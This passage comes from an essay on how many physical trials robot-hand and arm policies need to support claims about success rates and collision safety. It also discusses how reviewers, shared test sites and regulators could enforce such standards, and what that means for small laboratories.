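To report a single success rate, researchers need enough trials for the 95% confidence interval to extend no more than ten percentage points either way. In the worst case, a true rate of 50%, that takes 93 trials, which Abuelsamen rounds up to 100. A 20-point margin would take 21 trials, and a five-point margin 381.

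Comparing two policies requires a different calculation, because both start from the same arrangements of objects. Only the arrangements where one policy succeeds and the other fails help to separate them. If $q$ is the share of such arrangements and $\delta$ is the difference between the success rates, the number of matched pairs is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q} + 0.84\sqrt{q-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

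The constant 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For policies that succeed 50% and 70% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.2. Abuelsamen assumes that $q$ is 0.3, which gives 57 pairs, or 114 trials. Without matching, the same comparison would take 186 trials. The required number of pairs ranges from 37 if $q$ is 0.2 to 96 if $q$ is 0.5.

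For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of trials. Testing 20 objects five times each gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, which Abuelsamen considers enough for a first screening. A margin of ten points requires about 93 objects. Of the 39 papers in the survey whose notes give a usable count of unfamiliar objects, seven reached that number.

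Abuelsamen estimates how long it would take to compare two policies on three tasks. Each policy would run 57 matched trials and 100 trials with unfamiliar objects on each task, for a total of 942 trials. At one minute each, these would take about 16 hours, not counting repairs and scoring. AutoEval's station, which uses a simple gripper, would need more than a day at the rate it achieved, and Abuelsamen expects a more delicate hand to take several days.

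That estimate covers only the 20-object screening. Testing 93 objects five times each would raise the total to 3,132 trials and the time to about 52 hours. Testing each object once would reduce the total to 900 trials. One trial per object is usually the better way to estimate average success, because researchers learn more from a new object than from a fifth attempt with an old one. However, a single trial doesn't show which objects the robot fails on repeatedly.

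The protocol has other limits, most of which Abuelsamen states. Nobody has run it, and its numbers come from calculations instead of experience with robot hands. The literature doesn't report how often two policies disagree, so the value of 0.3 is a guess. In a comparison of twelve existing methods, none had all the measurements the protocol requires. Abuelsamen suggests trying it first on one task with one hand and publishing the result of every trial.

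For safety, the main problem is that Abuelsamen designed the protocol to measure performance. The closest it comes to measuring harm is a simulated test of how far the hand sinks into the object it holds, which shows whether a grasp is physically plausible. The protocol doesn't count collisions, excessive forces or human interventions in physical trials.

Adding a collision count would be easy, but there would be too few trials to measure rare harm. If a robot completes 100 trials without a collision, its true collision rate could still be 3%. Comparing two policies takes even more trials. If one policy collides in 1% of runs and the other in 2%, and their collisions are unrelated, the formula above gives about 2,300 matched pairs instead of 57.

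Measuring severity on a continuous scale could reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen cites work by Snyder and colleagues in which a difference that took 80 trials to establish with pass-or-fail results took 18 with graded scores. Researchers could probably reduce trials by a similar amount if they compared the peak force in each run instead of counting runs above a limit. But a lower average force doesn't rule out an occasional violent blow, so they would also need to publish the highest values.

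### No collisions in 20 trials

Suppose a paper reports that a table-clearing arm had no collisions in 20 trials in the laboratory where it was trained, and concludes that the robot is safe for homes. The result is worth publishing, but the conclusion covers rooms, objects and people that were not part of the trials.

Wang and colleagues summarise the studies they review with a fill-in sentence that could help to correct such a claim. It gives the operating assumptions and software version, what the method changes, and how and under what conditions the researchers measured the change. It also names the furthest stage at which they demonstrated an effect: the model's predictions, its plans, the robot's behaviour or long-term operation. If a field is empty, Wang and colleagues mark the claim as incomplete and don't guess. With some invented details, a version of the arm's claim that fits the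 evidence might read:

> Version 1.3 of the policy cleared familiar dishes from one table in its training laboratory in 17 of 20 attempts, each limited to two minutes. Nobody was within the robot's reach, and nobody stopped or helped it. An observer saw it touch only the dishes, the bin and the table top. Under these conditions, the true collision rate could be as high as 14%.

If a robot completes 20 independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 14%. If the researchers didn't record human interventions, they should say so, and the limit would then apply to the robot and its helpers together.

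The rewritten claim also shows how little the robot was tested. Twenty trials of up to two minutes each amount to at most 40 minutes of operation. If a wine glass stood near the arm's path in only four trials, the results are compatible with the arm hitting such a glass up to 53% of the time.

Each stronger claim in the next table needs more evidence. The figures assume independent trials and 95% confidence, except for the comparison of two policies, which uses Abuelsamen's formula.

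| Stronger claim | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The arm collides in at most 1% of runs at this table | About 300 trials without a collision, each with a newly drawn arrangement |
| It collides less often than an earlier policy | Blind trials from matched arrangements, about 2,300 pairs if the true rates are 1% and 2% |
| It collides in at most 1% of runs with unfamiliar dishes | One trial without a collision on each of about 300 randomly chosen new items; 93 items would give a limit of about 3% |
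| It collides in at most 1% of runs in dim light | About 300 more trials without a collision, in dim light |
| At most 5% of homes contain something it regularly hits | Supervised trials in 59 randomly chosen homes without a collision |
| It is safe for homes with people in them | Tests of stopping and contact force with dummies, a safety case, an agreed limit on the remaining risk, and monitoring after release |

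The word "regularly" in the fifth row matters because a visit of 20 runs would probably miss a rarer problem. If something in a home causes a collision in one run out of 100, 20 runs would reveal it only 18% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the researchers would need about 300 runs in that home, or roughly 17,700 across all 59. They could use fewer runs by testing difficult situations, such as a glass door in bright sunlight, but they would then need to know how common those situations are to estimate a collision rate.

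The claim that a robot is safe to deploy depends on both test results and a decision about how much risk is acceptable. A research paper could report the robot's stopping distances and the forces measured on a test dummy, but more trials wouldn't settle how much risk to accept.

Developers will probably change the software between tests. Wang and colleagues recommend freezing the exact version before testing and choosing the pass marks before anyone inspects the final results. The researchers would then run the old and new versions on the same cases and on any newly discovered hazards. If the new version failed, they would also have to show that they could restore the old one and that it still worked.

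### Who could enforce the standards

Reviewers could start with the easiest requirement, that the conclusion match the conditions tested. They can see from the paper alone that a trial in one laboratory doesn't support a claim about homes. They could also ask for the numbers of trials, collisions and interventions, but they couldn't detect a run that the researchers had left out.

Reviewers' preferences may discourage larger tests. Abuelsamen argues that the protocol will spread only if reviewers come to prefer a paper with 57 matched trials on a single task to one with 20 unmatched trials on each of five tasks. Abuelsamen sees no sign of this change in the 113 surveyed papers, but that evidence is indirect, because published papers don't show what reviewers asked for or which submissions they rejected.

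Conferences and journals could require a completed form with every submission. Domae and colleagues' report card would suit this, since they say papers can help readers simply by stating which items are missing. They could also require a file with the exact training configuration and the outcome of every trial, including excluded ones. Abuelsamen recommends releasing outcomes and configurations. The file would make accidental omissions easier to find, though it wouldn't prevent dishonesty.

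Shared test sites could go further by having people other than the developers run and score the trials. AutoEval and RoboArena show that researchers can test policies remotely or across several institutions. Neither currently provides a safety test, and Abuelsamen notes that AutoEval scores trials only as pass or fail and does not support tests under changed conditions. A shared site could buy force sensors and crash-test dummies once and use them for many laboratories, but its results would apply only to the robots and rooms it had.

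Regulators have little control over what a paper says, but they can require evidence before a company sells a product or keeps it in service. The EU already does this in its rules on learned safety functions, as does California in its demands on Waymo. Wang and colleagues add that a safety case should cover how new versions are approved, who has the authority to withdraw them, how incidents are reported, and how developers, integrators and operators share responsibility. A regulator could ask for all of this even if the original research paper contained none of it.

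There is little evidence that research venues have adopted such standards. Wang and colleagues describe their protocols as recommendations, not established standards. Abuelsamen found a slight rise in the share of papers that state a trial count, which could reflect pressure from reviewers or a change in habits.

### Small laboratories

The strongest objection to these standards is that they would shut out small laboratories. A company with twenty robots can run 942 trials in an afternoon, while a student with one fragile robot hand might lose weeks to repairs. If conferences required that many physical trials in every paper, some groups would probably switch to simulations, and readers would have less evidence about real machines.

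One reply is that the requirement should depend on the claim. A laboratory that can run only 20 trials could still publish them, with a conclusion like the rewritten one above. Counting collisions and interventions during those trials would take some attention but no extra robot time. Only researchers making broader claims would need more trials, and a company about to sell the robot should be able to pay for them.

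Better design can also make a small number of trials more informative. Testing two policies 20 times each on five tasks takes 200 trials and may not show a difference between them on any task. Abuelsamen's 57 matched pairs on one task take 114 trials and have a good chance of detecting a 20-point difference. This design suits a paper that claims an improvement, but it reveals less about how the policies do on other tasks, so it is a poor choice for a paper about versatility.

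These replies don't remove the disadvantage entirely. Reviewers may still prefer a broad claim backed by a company's 3,000 trials to a careful claim backed by 20, even if the smaller laboratory had the better idea. Sharing equipment, such as a standard set of 93 objects, could help, but laboratories would have to replace the objects regularly because they stop being unfamiliar once developers begin training on them.
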